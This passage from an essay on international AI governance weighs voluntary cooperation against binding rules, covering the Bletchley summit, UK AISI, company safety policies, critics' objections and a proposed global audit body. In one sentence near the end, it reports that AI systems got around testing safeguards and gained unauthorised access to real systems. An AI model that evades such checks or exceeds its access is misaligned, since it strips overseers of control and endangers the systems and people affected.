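Events since 2023 also give the gradualists some evidence. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 governments and leading companies committed to safety tests before release, and the summit also produced a new British AI Safety Institute, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). The institute had no power to compel anyone, but three years later, as UK AISI, it coordinates the international testing network and is drafting standards for the G20.

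Company safety policies followed a similar path. Developers promised in 2024 to publish them, and California later required large developers to do so. Gradualists predict this shift from voluntary promise to legal obligation. But the law mostly required what the leading companies were already doing, so it was shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues.

One of three complaints critics make about modest cooperation is that it takes the place of binding rules. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If talks on the voluntary compact drag on, they will delay that law. It is too early to say that this has happened, and Britain is still going ahead with a cybersecurity bill that would require essential services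 to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

Critics also say that cooperation lets governments look active while doing little. Brookings warned that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problems while letting governments appear to be doing something. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* made a similar criticism of Bletchley, noting that a Chinese delegate was still pleading for a network of safety institutes after governments had signed the summit's declaration. The network formed a year later, which counts against this criticism, though China is not a member.

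The most serious objection is that modest arrangements break down when their demands increase. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists reports that leading companies have fallen short of promises to invest in safety, rushed out products and published safety frameworks without firm commitments. Mengesha points out that Anthropic has reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. Anthropic has at least openly stated its exit condition in advance, and a party in an assurance game would set the same kind of condition.

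Governments have behaved similarly. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which required little of them. Neither had joined the September call by the day after its release, and neither signed in Paris, where the demands were greater. The United States also changed presidents in between, so the greater demands may not be the reason.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) differs from both camps in arguing that major change could come from a crisis, and that governments should have treaty frameworks ready when one arrives. The break-in at Hugging Face was a small test of this idea. Two months later, the September signatories cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The incident apparently helped produce an ambitious appeal, but no government had an agreement ready to turn that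 appeal into an obligation.

On this evidence, early cooperation has been good at building the capacity to test models but poor at making anyone accept a result that goes against their interests. Early steps such as counting chips or agreeing on who may certify a test are therefore worth more than another declaration of shared principles. Unlike a declaration, they make a later duty easier to check and give members something to withhold.

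Lawrence Wong suggested in October that an independent global body could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). Such a body could begin with duties that place almost no burden on developers. Its members would need to agree on the penalty, including what they will withhold and from whom, while the duties are still light, because a developer facing a three-month delay will have strong reason to oppose the penalty as well as the delay.
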